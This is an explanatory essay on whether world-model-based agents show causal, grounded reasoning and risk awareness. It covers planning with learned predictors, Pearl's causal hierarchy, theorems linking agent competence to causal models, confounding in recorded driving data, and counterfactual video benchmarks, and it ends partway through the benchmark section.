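# Whether World-Model-Based Agents Show Grounded Reasoning and Risk Awareness in Practice

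## What are world-model-based agents, grounded reasoning and risk awareness?

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes over time, usually given the actions of an agent in it. The agent may be a robot arm, the driving software of a car or a program that plays a video game. An agent is world-model-based if it uses such a predictor to choose its actions, or if its policy (the rule that maps its observations to actions) was trained in an environment simulated by one.

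Interest in these agents rests on the expectation that a system able to predict the results of its actions should handle cause and effect better than one that only reacts. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for this at length in 2022. Many researchers also hope that such a system will do less damage. Whether it does is an empirical question, but it is hard to test while the terms are loosely defined. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply "world model" to dynamics predictors, video generators, learned simulators and systems that output both predictions and actions.

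### The two parts of a world model, and how an agent plans with them

An agent rarely observes the whole state of its environment. What it has is a history $h_t$: everything it has observed up to time $t$, and every action it took before then. An encoder $e$ compresses that history into a latent state,

$$z_t = e(h_t),$$

and a predictor gives a probability distribution over the next latent state, given the action $a_t$:

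$$p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

*Towards Safe World Models*, a safety survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a fuller version in which the predictor also outputs the next observation, a reward and a safety cost. The safety cost matters here because a model without one predicts positions or pictures, and another component has to determine which of them are bad.

Suppose a robot arm has to slide a glass 20 centimetres along a table to a tray, and the glass stands close to the table's edge. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

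1. The camera images and the record of the arm's recent movements make up $h_t$. The encoder turns them into $z_t$, perhaps a few hundred numbers. If training went well, one could recover the distance between glass and edge from those numbers, though nobody told the encoder to store it.
2. A planner proposes two action sequences: a quick push straight to the tray, and a slower push that veers away from the edge.
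3. For each push, the planner feeds $z_t$ and the first motor command into the predictor, draws a next latent state from the output, feeds that back in with the second command, and carries on to the end of the push. The chain of predicted states is a rollout. Because the predictor gives probabilities, the planner draws 100 rollouts for each push. The quick push covers the full distance but sends the glass over the edge in 8 rollouts of the 100. The slow push stops 3 centimetres short and loses the glass in 1.
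4. The planner scores each push as $S = g - wf$, where $g$ is the share of the distance covered, $f$ the share of rollouts that end in a fall, and $w$ the weight on a fall. With $w = 10$, the quick push gets $1.00 - 0.80 = 0.20$ and the slow one $0.85 - 0.10 = 0.75$.
5. The arm begins the slow push. Typically it carries out only the first command, takes a new image, encodes it and plans again.

Engineers call this cycle of planning, acting briefly and replanning model predictive control. It limits the damage from prediction errors because a fresh observation corrects the predicted state after every step. Other scoring rules are possible. In the version that Zhu presents, the planner encodes the desired outcome as $z_g$ and searches for the actions that minimise the expected distance between $z_g$ and the predicted state $H$ steps ahead. This rule has no separate penalty for breakage, so a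 push that would make the glass fall scores worse only to the extent that a glass on the floor is far from $z_g$ in latent space.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy does the same job without a prediction step. It maps the image and an instruction such as "put the glass on the tray" directly to motor commands, which it learns to do mostly by imitating human demonstrations. It may well move the glass safely, but it produces no prediction of a fall that an engineer could inspect, and it doesn't compare possible pushes by their likely outcomes.

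### Families and uses

World models differ most in what they predict. Latent models such as PlaNet and Dreamer predict compact internal states, so rollouts take little compute, but a person cannot easily check whether the models represent the table edge. Value-oriented models keep only what planning for a task requires. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, predicts rewards, values and promising moves without reconstructing what the game looks like. If an agent handling the glass used this design and its reward ignored spills, training would not push the model to track how full the glass is.

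Video-generating models such as Genie, also from DeepMind, produce future images. Their advantage is that a person can watch the predicted fall, though a convincing clip can still have the physics wrong. Spatial models predict where objects will be. OccWorld, a driving model, forecasts which parts of three-dimensional space will be occupied. Such a model represents distances explicitly, but it may miss a glass hidden behind a jug. Wang and colleagues, who draw up this classification, stress that the families overlap, and they add a hybrid group that predicts futures and actions jointly. Some hybrids are hard to classify. Fast-WAM, which Zhu describes, learns to predict future video frames during training but generates actions at run time without predicting any, and it does about as well as systems that do.

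A world model of any family can be used for planning at run time, for training a policy, or for evaluating one. The arm above used its model for planning. In training, the rollouts happen earlier. A policy practises on thousands of simulated pushes, and afterwards acts at once without rollouts. The world model's errors may persist in the policy, where they are harder to find. In evaluation, engineers run a finished policy inside the world model and count the simulated breakages, without breaking real glasses. The count is informative only if the model's errors are independent of the policy's. For example, if a world model represents the table as 5 centimetres longer than it is, a policy trained in that model would pass every test in it but push real glasses onto the floor.

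The ideas behind world-model-based agents date back to at least 1990, when three versions were presented at a single conference. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, trained one neural network to model how an agent's inputs and actions relate to "pain" and "pleasure" signals, and used it to train a second network that controlled the agent. Thrun (1990), in *Planning with an Adaptive World Model*, optimised plans through a chain of learned models. Richard Sutton presented Dyna, which trains one policy alternately on real and hypothetical experience. In the maze experiment in his *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, a system that took 100 hypothetical steps for each real one had generally found the best route by its fourth trip. Sutton cites still earlier work, and his overview paper,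 *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, already describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect". The term "world model" became popular again when Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent entirely inside an environment that its own world model generated, then moved the policy back to the actual environment. According to the companion paper *World Models* (2018), they had built the models from observations recorded in the games themselves. PlaNet then planned from camera pixels in a learned latent space, Dreamer and its successors trained policies on large numbers of latent rollouts, and DayDreamer applied the approach to physical robots.

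### Pearl's three levels

Claims that world models capture cause and effect usually rely on computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between questions of association, intervention and counterfactuals. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) illustrates the three types with aspirin, and made-up numbers show how much their answers can differ.

Say 200 people have headaches, 100 severe and 100 mild, and 80 of the severe sufferers and 20 of the mild ones take aspirin. An hour later, the headache is gone for 50% of the severe sufferers who took aspirin and 20% of those who didn't. Among the mild sufferers, it is gone for 95% of those who took aspirin and 80% of those who didn't.

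Association, written $P(y \mid x)$, is what we can infer about $y$ from observing $x$. Of the 100 people who took aspirin, 59 are now free of pain, compared with 68 of the 100 who did not. An observer who cannot see how bad each headache is should therefore expect a person who takes aspirin to be less likely to be free of pain an hour later.

Intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns what happens to $y$ if somebody sets $x$ from outside. If all 200 people were given aspirin, 145 would recover (72.5%). If none were, 100 would recover (50%). These figures assume that severity was the only relevant difference between those who took aspirin and those who did not. Under that assumption aspirin helps, although it looked harmful in the raw records.

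A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in one past case if something had been different. For example, a woman with a severe headache took aspirin and recovered, and we want to know whether she would have recovered without it. Among 100 people like her, 50 would recover with aspirin and 20 without it. If those 20 are all among the 50, then 30 of the 50 owe their recovery to aspirin. If none of them are, because aspirin prolongs some people's headaches, then all 50 do. No trial can show which is true, since nobody can both take and not take the same pill, so deciding between them requires an assumption about how aspirin works.

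A model that learns from passive video, predicting the next frame from earlier ones, works at the level of association. Zhu notes that such a model implicitly averages over the behaviour in its data. The predictor $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$ has the right form for questions about intervention because it takes the action as an input, but its answers can still be wrong. If the people who steered the robot during data collection pushed gently whenever they saw a wobble that the camera missed, the data have the aspirin problem, and gentle pushes will look more dangerous than they are.

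The field also uses "counterfactual" more loosely than Pearl does. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual edits" to mean changes to the action or premise of a rollout, many of which Pearl would call interventions. A counterfactual question in his sense would be whether a glass that actually fell would have stayed up if it had been pushed more slowly on the same slightly wet table. To answer it, an agent must first infer from the fall that the table was wet, then rerun the push at the slower speed with the wetness held fixed. An ordinary rollout from the starting image skips that inference.

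### Grounded reasoning

Reasoning is grounded when its predictions come from contact with the environment, change correctly when the environment or the action changes, and guide the agent's choices. An agent can meet any two of these conditions without meeting the third, so each needs its own test.

The crudest way to test whether a model's predictions depend on its camera is to blank out the camera. If the predictions stay the same, they were not coming from the camera. It is harder to test whether predictions change correctly. Chu and colleagues ask for rollouts that stay coherent over many steps, respond in a sensible direction when the action changes, and obey the laws of the domain, and they point out that none of these implies the others. For example, a model might predict the same smooth slide to the tray whatever push it is given, which is coherent but useless. Another might change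 its prediction with every change of push but predict that the glass passes through the jug.

A system can make excellent predictions without using them to choose its actions, and this is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. In the glass example, raising the quick push's fall rate from 8 in 100 to 9 doesn't affect the arm's choice, because the slow push still scores higher. Lowering it to 2 in 100 gives the quick push a score of 0.80 against the slow push's 0.75, so the arm switches to the quick push. An experimenter can therefore test whether predictions guide the arm's choices by deliberately corrupting the rollouts. If even gross corruption doesn't change the arm's behaviour, the arm wasn't using the predictions.

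Training on sensor data does not guarantee that a model is grounded. Zhu gives the counterexample of an encoder that maps every history to the same constant, $z_t = c$. The predictor then only has to output $c$, so its error is zero on any quantity of real camera footage, even though the latent state contains no information. Designers of latent models call this failure collapse and add terms to the training objective to prevent it. Milder versions are harder to rule out, because the encoder may keep what is easy to predict, such as the pattern of the tablecloth, and lose the water level in the glass. The latent state should be what Zhu calls control-sufficient, meaning that an agent working from $z_t$ alone could do as well as one with the full history. Low prediction error does not establish that. Control-sufficiency for a task that ignores spills would also not establish that the state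 is good enough to prevent them.

An agent can get stuck in old behaviour even if its world model keeps learning from real experience. Sutton ran three versions of Dyna in a maze and, after 1,000 steps, blocked the short path and opened a longer one. Two versions found the new route after about 800 more steps. The third collected almost no more rewards in the 2,000 steps after the change, although it also had a world model and kept acting in the real maze.

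A model trained without sensors does not necessarily lack grounding, either. Language models learn mostly from text, yet researchers have found evidence of internal board representations in Othello-GPT, a model trained only on sequences of game moves. Zhu cautions that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions. The type of training data is therefore weak evidence for or against grounding, and tests have to examine how predictions and choices respond to change.

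### Risk awareness

Risk awareness means representing possible harms and their likelihood, recognising one's own uncertainty, and acting differently because of both. Everyday speech treats these three abilities as one because a careful person usually has them all, but machines often have one without the others.

If the weight on a fall in the arm example drops from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, the quick push scores 0.92 and the slow one 0.84, so the arm takes the quick push. Its world model still predicts that 8 glasses in 100 will break. That prediction is sound, and a better world model would not help. If the choice is wrong, the fault is in the score. A planner may also put an enormous weight on breakage and still report no danger, because its model never represented the event. An accident alone is therefore poor evidence about which component failed. Wang and colleagues warn against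 automatically blaming the predictive model for a collision when the safety cost may have been wrong.

Uncertainty is a separate matter, and it comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the environment. A glass on an uneven surface may tip or not, and no amount of data will settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, as when the arm has only ever handled empty glasses and this one is full. A single probability doesn't distinguish the two. A common remedy is to train several predictors separately and compare their estimates. If five predictors all put the chance of a fall at 6%, the average is 6%. If the estimates are 1%, 1%, 2%, 1% and 25%, the average is also 6%, but the disagreement is a sign that the situation lies outside what the predictors learned. None of this requires a notion of harm, since predictors can disagree about where a glass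 will stop without having any output for whether it breaks.

Uncertainty does not by itself make an agent cautious, either. Dyna-Q+, one version of Dyna in Sutton's experiments, recorded how long ago it had last tried each action in each place, and treated the consequences of long-untried actions as uncertain. It then added a bonus for those actions, proportional to the square root of the elapsed time. When Sutton opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, only Dyna-Q+ found it. Seeking out the unknown is sensible in a maze where the worst outcome is a wasted step. Near a glass at the edge of a table, one would instead want a penalty for actions whose results the model cannot predict, even though the estimate of uncertainty could be identical.

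An agent can also behave cautiously for reasons unrelated to prediction. An engineer can keep breakages low by capping the arm's speed at a crawl, or by adding a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. But a low breakage count under a speed cap doesn't show whether the arm's own model represents falling, and Wang and colleagues note that a runtime shield can prevent harm while a defect further upstream goes undiagnosed. To be credited with risk awareness, the agent would have to vary its behaviour with the risk. For example, it would move the arm slowly near the edge of the table, faster in the middle, and slowly again when handling an unfamiliar kind of glass.

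## Why expect a world model to give an agent causal understanding?

### LeCun's case

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He grants that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he doesn't think they lead to real intelligence. The roboticist Martin Hebert made a similar point about coffee mugs in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Picking up a mug involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the mug, and people write down very little of that.

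The other half of the case concerns planning. An agent choosing among untried actions needs a way to predict where each would lead. LeCun, whom ABC News quotes, thinks a world model enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, is a design for such an agent. The abstract, which Benzon reproduces in *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lists a configurable predictive world model and behaviour driven by intrinsic motivation among its components. All the modules are differentiable, according to the summary in *[LeCun] A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), so a planner can in principle calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted outcome, and gradually improve the action.

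The paper's main technical proposal is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It belongs to the latent family, so it doesn't have to predict unforeseeable details, such as the exact ripples on the water in a moving glass. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to pursue the idea, similarly says in a statement in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026) that much real-world sensor data is unpredictable and that generative approaches work badly on it.

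A world model as LeCun defines it should give an agent causal understanding, because it predicts the consequences of the agent's own actions, and those predictions answer what Pearl calls intervention questions. But one challenge LeCun's paper poses is how machines can learn to represent the world, predict and act "largely by observation", and observation alone yields associations. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the startup World Labs, describes world models in terms of association, saying they learn "the statistical structure of space and time". A system could learn that structure perfectly and still be wrong about the effects of its actions.

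LeCun's argument therefore needs a further step, from good prediction to correct prediction under intervention. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) finds this step missing from LeJEPA, a recent joint-embedding method. LeJEPA has formal guarantees about what its representation recovers, but it does not by itself specify the causal variables, mechanisms or intervention targets that an agent needs in order to act.

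AMI Labs does not yet sell a product that could test the argument. The Paris company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, told a conference that the company was in a "research and building phase", but he did not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. French Tech Journal's guide to the company also describes LeWorldModel, a research model that applies the JEPA design to raw pixels, but it is unclear whether AMI released it.

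### The rival view

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. In his view, an agent can behave intelligently by acting, sensing the result and acting again, without any internal representation. Large policies that handle many tasks with no explicit prediction step seem to support this view.

Other researchers accept that capable agents need a world model but doubt that anyone has to build one in, because they expect it to form inside a network as a by-product of training. Their standard example is a language model trained to play Othello. When experimenters altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside the range it had trained on, so the network was using the representation. But Othello is a small world with exact rules, and researchers still dispute whether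 language models' high scores on tests of causal reasoning reflect real causal reasoning.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, proves much less than its title suggests. People often cite its result, the good regulator theorem, to argue that every capable agent has a model, but the "model" in the theorem is a deterministic policy, which could take the same action in every state. Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and their colleagues at Google DeepMind have since proved two stronger theorems, one about agents that cope with new environments and one about agents that pursue new goals.

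### What an agent must know to adapt to new environments

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it still makes good decisions after its environment changes, without retraining. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, plus a table for each variable giving the probability of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. We can use such a network to calculate the effects of interventions as well as associations between variables.

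The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a utility. A local intervention then changes the environment by setting, shifting or flipping a variable without reference to the others. The change can also be a mixture, in which one of several interventions is picked at random. The agent knows which change has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that isn't told needs at least the same knowledge. The agent's regret, $\delta$, is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy in the changed environment.

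Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its decisions determine the entire causal network over the variables that influence the utility, both the arrows and the probabilities. If the agent's regret is nonzero but bounded by a small $\delta$, one can still recover an approximate network. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to $\delta$, and it may omit weak arrows.

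The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In an invented example, a controller makes a roadside sign either flash an ice warning or stay blank, and scores 1 if the sign is right and 0 if it is wrong. After frost, the true chance of ice is 80%. An experimenter who knows the scoring rule but cannot see inside the controller can recover the 80% as follows.

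1. The experimenter imposes frost and informs the controller. The sign flashes.
2. The experimenter imposes frost but also heats the road until it is dry. The sign stays blank.
3. Now the experimenter announces a gamble. With probability $q$ the frosty road stays as it is, and otherwise the heating comes on. The chance of ice is $0.8q$, so flashing is the better choice only if $0.8q > 0.5$, that is, if $q > 0.625$.
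4. The experimenter varies $q$ and finds that the sign switches at 0.625. Dividing 0.5 by 0.625 gives 0.8.
5. The experimenter repeats the procedure without frost, mixing in a road forced to be icy, and gets 0.1. Since 0.8 and 0.1 differ, frost affects ice.

The general proof starts from the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards through their causes. If the controller is imperfect, the experimenter can infer the chance of ice only approximately. For example, if the controller's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and the experimenter would infer a chance between 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, and learned the causal networks from the agents' decisions.

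The theorem holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average, so no sensible decision depends on it.

A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. The sign meets this condition because its flashing doesn't melt the ice. So does a doctor who sorts patients by risk. Richens and Everitt give the example of such a doctor moving to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. Driving a car or pushing a glass does not meet the condition. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and Kori and Russo cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan whose title claims that extension.

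The agent must also cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which no robot does. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to have some causal knowledge, but less than the full network. They also warn that training for reward in many environments doesn't guarantee success. If the training data fit several causal networks, the agent cannot learn which is right, and it will fail in some of the changed environments however long it trains.

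### What an agent must know to pursue new goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, held the environment fixed and varied the goal. Here the agent's actions do affect what happens next, so the setting is closer to robotics. Their assumptions about the environment are:

- It has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state in full.
- The next state depends only on the current state and action, by rules that never change.
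- The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.
- At least two actions are available.

A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. With $\delta = 0.1$, it must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best possible agent would succeed 80%.

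Write $P$ for the true probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\hat{P}$ for the estimate that one can extract from the agent's policy. Richens and colleagues prove that for $n > 1$

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The bound shrinks as goals get longer and as the failure rate falls. When $\delta$ is very small and $n$ is very large, the error scales as $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term in $1/n$. Even a fairly unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model if it can achieve long enough goals.

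To extract the model, one again looks for the point where the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot arm pushes a wooden block towards a slot, and the block goes in 70% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) The arm can always fetch the block and try again. Its goal is to get the block in either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times in 10 pushes, and it must commit to one of the two. At $r = 6$, a perfect agent chooses "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. At $r = 7$, it chooses "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. A switch at 7 implies that the push works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pushes, a switch at 70 narrows the range to between 69.4% and 70.4%.

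The procedure requires only the policy, so it would work on a system whose internals are secret. Richens and colleagues ran a simplified version on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. The extracted model's average error was still low, and it fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, but the test environment was far simpler than a real one such as a kitchen.

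A second theorem in the paper shows that the requirement does not hold for agents that only pursue goals their next action must achieve. Such an agent's policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities, even if the policy is optimal, because the agent can pick the best action without representing how likely that action is to work.

Two features of the main theorem limit what it implies about danger. The first is that its error bound is loose for rare events. With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound allows an error of about 7 percentage points for an outcome with probability 50%. For an outcome with probability 1%, it allows about 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent might have learned that the event never happens. Reducing the allowed error to a tenth of that probability would take goals with about 22,000 steps. Many accidents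 are low-probability transitions, which Richens and colleagues acknowledge agents need not learn.

The other assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible damage. For example, the theorem does not cover an environment where a glass can shatter, unless somebody is always on hand to replace it. An agent's competence in a world where every mistake can be undone is therefore weak evidence about how it represents irreversible mistakes.

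### Why new environments demand more causal knowledge than new goals

Together, the two theorems imply that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Richens and colleagues give an abstract argument for this. As a concrete example, a robot in a greenhouse might see at every time step whether the heater is hot and whether a red lamp is lit, and the two nearly always match. From experience, it learns a table of how each of its actions changes the probabilities of the four combinations. It can use this table to plan for any goal, such as getting the heater hot by evening. It doesn't need to know whether the heater switches the lamp on or the lamp's circuit switches the heater on, because the table is the same in both cases.

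Now a technician unscrews the lamp. If the heater drives the lamp, the greenhouse stays warm, but if the lamp's circuit drives the heater, the plants will soon freeze. The robot's table was good enough for every goal anyone could set before the technician arrived, but it can't distinguish these two cases.

This matters for an agent in the real world because deployment usually brings changes that nobody made during training. A robot that follows a hundred different instructions in one laboratory has shown that it can generalise over goals, but that is only indirect evidence of how it would perform in a new kitchen. The table does contain some causal information, since it covers the effects of the robot's own actions, and Richens and colleagues leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to pursue goals.

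### From competence to a model, not the reverse

Both theorems show that if an agent performs well, its policy encodes a model. Advocates of world-model-based agents usually hope for the converse, that giving an agent a model will make it perform well. But an agent given a model can still perform badly, because the model may be wrong or the agent may not use it.

Richens and Everitt do prove one result that supports the advocates. Given an approximately correct causal model, an agent can work out decisions with low regret after any of a wide class of interventions, and the regret grows in proportion to the model's errors. But the conditions are demanding. The model must be causal, its probabilities must be nearly right, and it must include every common cause of its variables. The agent also needs a way to compute decisions from the model. Calling a predictor trained on recorded video a world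 model does not ensure that any of these conditions hold.

The theorems also don't settle whether engineers should build a model in. Richens and colleagues argue that their result favours explicitly model-based designs, since general agents have to learn a model anyway and an explicit one is easier to plan with and inspect. One could also conclude that there is no need to build a model in, because training for competence will produce it. The theorem is compatible with both conclusions, but it rules out Brooks's position, at least for agents that are competent at long and varied goals in the kind of environment it covers.

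The result also leaves open whether and how the agent uses its model. For example, the method above could extract accurate transition probabilities from a lookup table that lists the right action for every history and goal, even though no part of the table predicts anything. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it.

### How accurate records can mislead an agent

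The goal theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant. Real agents don't, so a learned world model can have errors that fitting the data better will not correct.

Suppose a delivery company trains a world model on records of 10,000 trips by human drivers. The records contain the speed of each van and whether it crashed, but not the state of the road. The road was icy on 20% of the trips. Drivers could see the ice, and they slowed down on 90% of icy trips and 10% of dry ones.

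| Road and speed | Trips | Collisions | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy, slow | 1,800 | 180 | 10% |
| Icy, fast | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Dry, slow | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Dry, fast | 7,200 | 216 | 3% |

Driving fast triples the risk of a collision on either kind of road, but the world model cannot tell the two kinds apart. It learns that 188 of the 2,600 slow trips (7.2%) and 276 of the 7,400 fast trips (3.7%) ended in a collision, so fast driving appears to be about half as dangerous as slow driving. This is the aspirin problem again, because 69% of the slow trips were on ice, compared with 3% of the fast ones.

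What would happen if the company set the speed itself? If every driver went slowly, the collision rate would be

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 2.8\%,$$

and if every driver went fast it would be

$$0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 3\% = 8.4\%.$$

A planner that uses the model to avoid collisions will choose to drive fast, which raises the collision rate from the human drivers' 4.6% to 8.4%. Increasing the penalty for collisions makes the problem worse, because it strengthens the planner's preference for driving fast, which the model wrongly predicts is safer.

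The usual checks would not reveal the problem. The model's predictions are correct for the drivers it learned from, so it would pass a test on new records of the same drivers. Data from ten million more trips would only make the 7.2% and 3.7% estimates more precise. Five models trained separately on these records would agree, which would wrongly suggest that there was nothing left to learn.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, state the problem as a theorem. Let $f(x,a)$ be the best possible prediction from recorded data, given what the agent sees, $x$, and the action, $a$. Let $m(x,a)$ be the true average outcome when the agent itself sets the action. Then the expected squared error of $f$, once the agent acts, is at least

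$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m(x,a) - f(x,a)\right)^2\right].$$

More data of the same sort cannot reduce the error below that floor. In the ice example, $f$ and $m$ differ by 4.4 percentage points for slow driving and 4.7 for fast. In Song and Cai's linear case, the gap depends on how strongly the hidden variable affects the outcome, and on how much the hidden variable's average differs between cases where people happened to take the action and cases where somebody imposed it. If either is zero, the gap disappears.

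Song and Cai are concerned with language-model agents that operate several software services. An agent might see many payment updates followed by shipments and learn the sequence accurately. But if a clerk's approval of the order triggers both, updating a payment won't cause a shipment, and an agent that predicts one will be wrong. In a chain of services, this error carries into later predictions. Song and Cai show that it may grow, shrink or cancel out along the way, depending on how the services affect one another.

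A gap of this kind does not always lead to a bad choice. If the drivers had slowed down on only 30% of icy trips, the recorded collision rates would be 4.9% for slow driving and 7.4% for fast. Both would still be wrong, but the planner would correctly choose to go slowly. The ranking reverses only when the people in the records respond strongly enough to something the model does not observe. Careful experts do respond this way, so records of skilled behaviour can be the most misleading.

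### When a prediction counts as causal

Researchers use "causal world model" to mean several things. Richens and colleagues count any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error as a world model. When the agent can observe its whole environment, such a model covers the effects of the agent's own actions. The causal network in Richens and Everitt's theorem must also predict what happens when something other than the agent changes a variable.

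Kori and Russo offer a definition that starts from raw observations. Their causal world model has an encoder, a predictor and a scoring rule, like those of the arm that pushed the glass. Its state $r_t$, though, is made up of objects, their attributes and their relations, such as a red block leaning on a blue one, and another component turns predicted states back into images. The useful part of their account is a condition for reading the predictor causally. The equation

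$$P(r_{t+1} \mid r_t, a_t = a) = P(r_{t+1} \mid r_t, do(a_t = a))$$

holds if three things are true. An action in the records must be the same thing as the action the agent will later take. Every action must sometimes occur in every relevant state. And either chance must have determined the actions, or no hidden factor may influence both action and outcome once $r_t$ is known. Without these conditions the left-hand side is only a prediction. The delivery company's model violates the last condition because ice influenced both speed and collisions but is missing from the state.

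The definition is a framework, and Kori and Russo leave practical algorithms and experiments to future work. The definition still suggests what the delivery company could do.

One option is to act and observe. If the company sets each van's speed by tossing a coin, ice can no longer influence speed, and the new records will show collision rates of 2.8% for slow vans and 8.4% for fast ones. But half the vans will drive fast, whether or not there is ice. The average collision rate during the trial is 5.6%, or about 96 more collisions per 10,000 trips than the human drivers would have had, which is a reason to run such trials in simulators or where the stakes are low.

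Letting the agent drive may not be enough. An agent that starts by driving fast, and trusts its own experience over the old records, will see a rate near 8.4%. Since that exceeds the 7.2% its model predicts for slow driving, it will try slow driving and learn its true rate. But if the human drivers had slowed down on only 1% of dry trips, the recorded rate for slow driving would be 9.6%, and the agent would keep driving fast without ever learning the true rate for slow driving.

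The company could instead record the hidden variable. With an ice sensor in every van, the model would learn the four rates in the table, and the company could weight them by how often ice occurs, as in the two calculations above. LeCun's argument about sensory data is strong here, because a camera may record the sheen on a frozen road that a written log omits, making the hidden common cause visible. But this helps only if the encoder keeps the sheen, and an encoder designed to discard unpredictable detail may not.

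Finally, the company may already know something about the causal structure. It cannot learn that structure from the records alone, because several causal graphs usually fit the same observational data and can predict different effects for the same action. But suppose it knows that some vans had a faulty speed limiter that kept them slow in all weather, and that the fault was unrelated to where or when they drove. Ice did not affect those vans' speed, so the company can treat their 2.8% collision rate as the rate it would get by slowing every van. It still cannot learn the 8.4% rate for fast driving from these vans, but 2.8% is well below the current 4.6%, which is enough to justify slowing the whole fleet.

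## Do current world models predict what follows when one thing is changed?

The delivery company's model failed because it had learned which speeds tend to go with collisions, but the company needed to know what would happen if it changed the speed. Researchers can test for this kind of failure by giving a model the same starting situation twice, changing one thing, and checking whether the two predictions differ in the right way. Tests that several groups published in 2026 show that models fairly often predict the effects of obvious changes correctly, such as gentle versus violent acceleration, but usually fail when the change involves friction, weight or timing.

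### How two plausible predictions can both be wrong

A prediction is plausible if it could pass for something that really happened. To be causally correct, it must also change as reality would when an input changes. Let $x_0$ be the first frame of a video, $a$ how hard a car brakes, and $y$ the distance it takes to stop. A model that has learned nothing about the effect of braking force could still draw its predictions from

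$$p(y \mid x_0) = \sum_a p(a \mid x_0)\, p(y \mid x_0, a),$$

which is the spread of stopping distances across everything drivers do in that situation. Every prediction would look realistic, since some driver does stop like that. But the predictions would be the same on average whatever braking force one asked for.

A benchmark that scores one video at a time can miss this. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, therefore score videos in pairs. They took 319 starting frames from real driving footage and real robot-arm footage, each from just before an action begins. For each frame they wrote two prompts that describe the same scene and differ in one physical variable. Neither prompt mentions the result, so the model has to work it out. Nine video generators then produced one video per prompt, and an AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, marked each video and each pair as pass or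 fail on four criteria:

- **Adherence.** Each video must show the requested action, and the two actions must visibly differ in the way the prompts require.
- **Physics.** Nothing may teleport or change shape impossibly, and the two videos must match until the change and then diverge as physics predicts.
- **Environment.** The background and camera must stay stable within each video and nearly identical across the pair.
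- **Outcome.** The two final states must differ in the right direction. This criterion applies only to pairs.

As an invented example, suppose a world model is given two prompts, one in which a car brakes gently from 50 km/h and one in which it brakes hard. The car needs 48 metres to stop at 2 m/s² and 12 metres at 8 m/s², but the model generates a stop of about 24 metres for both.

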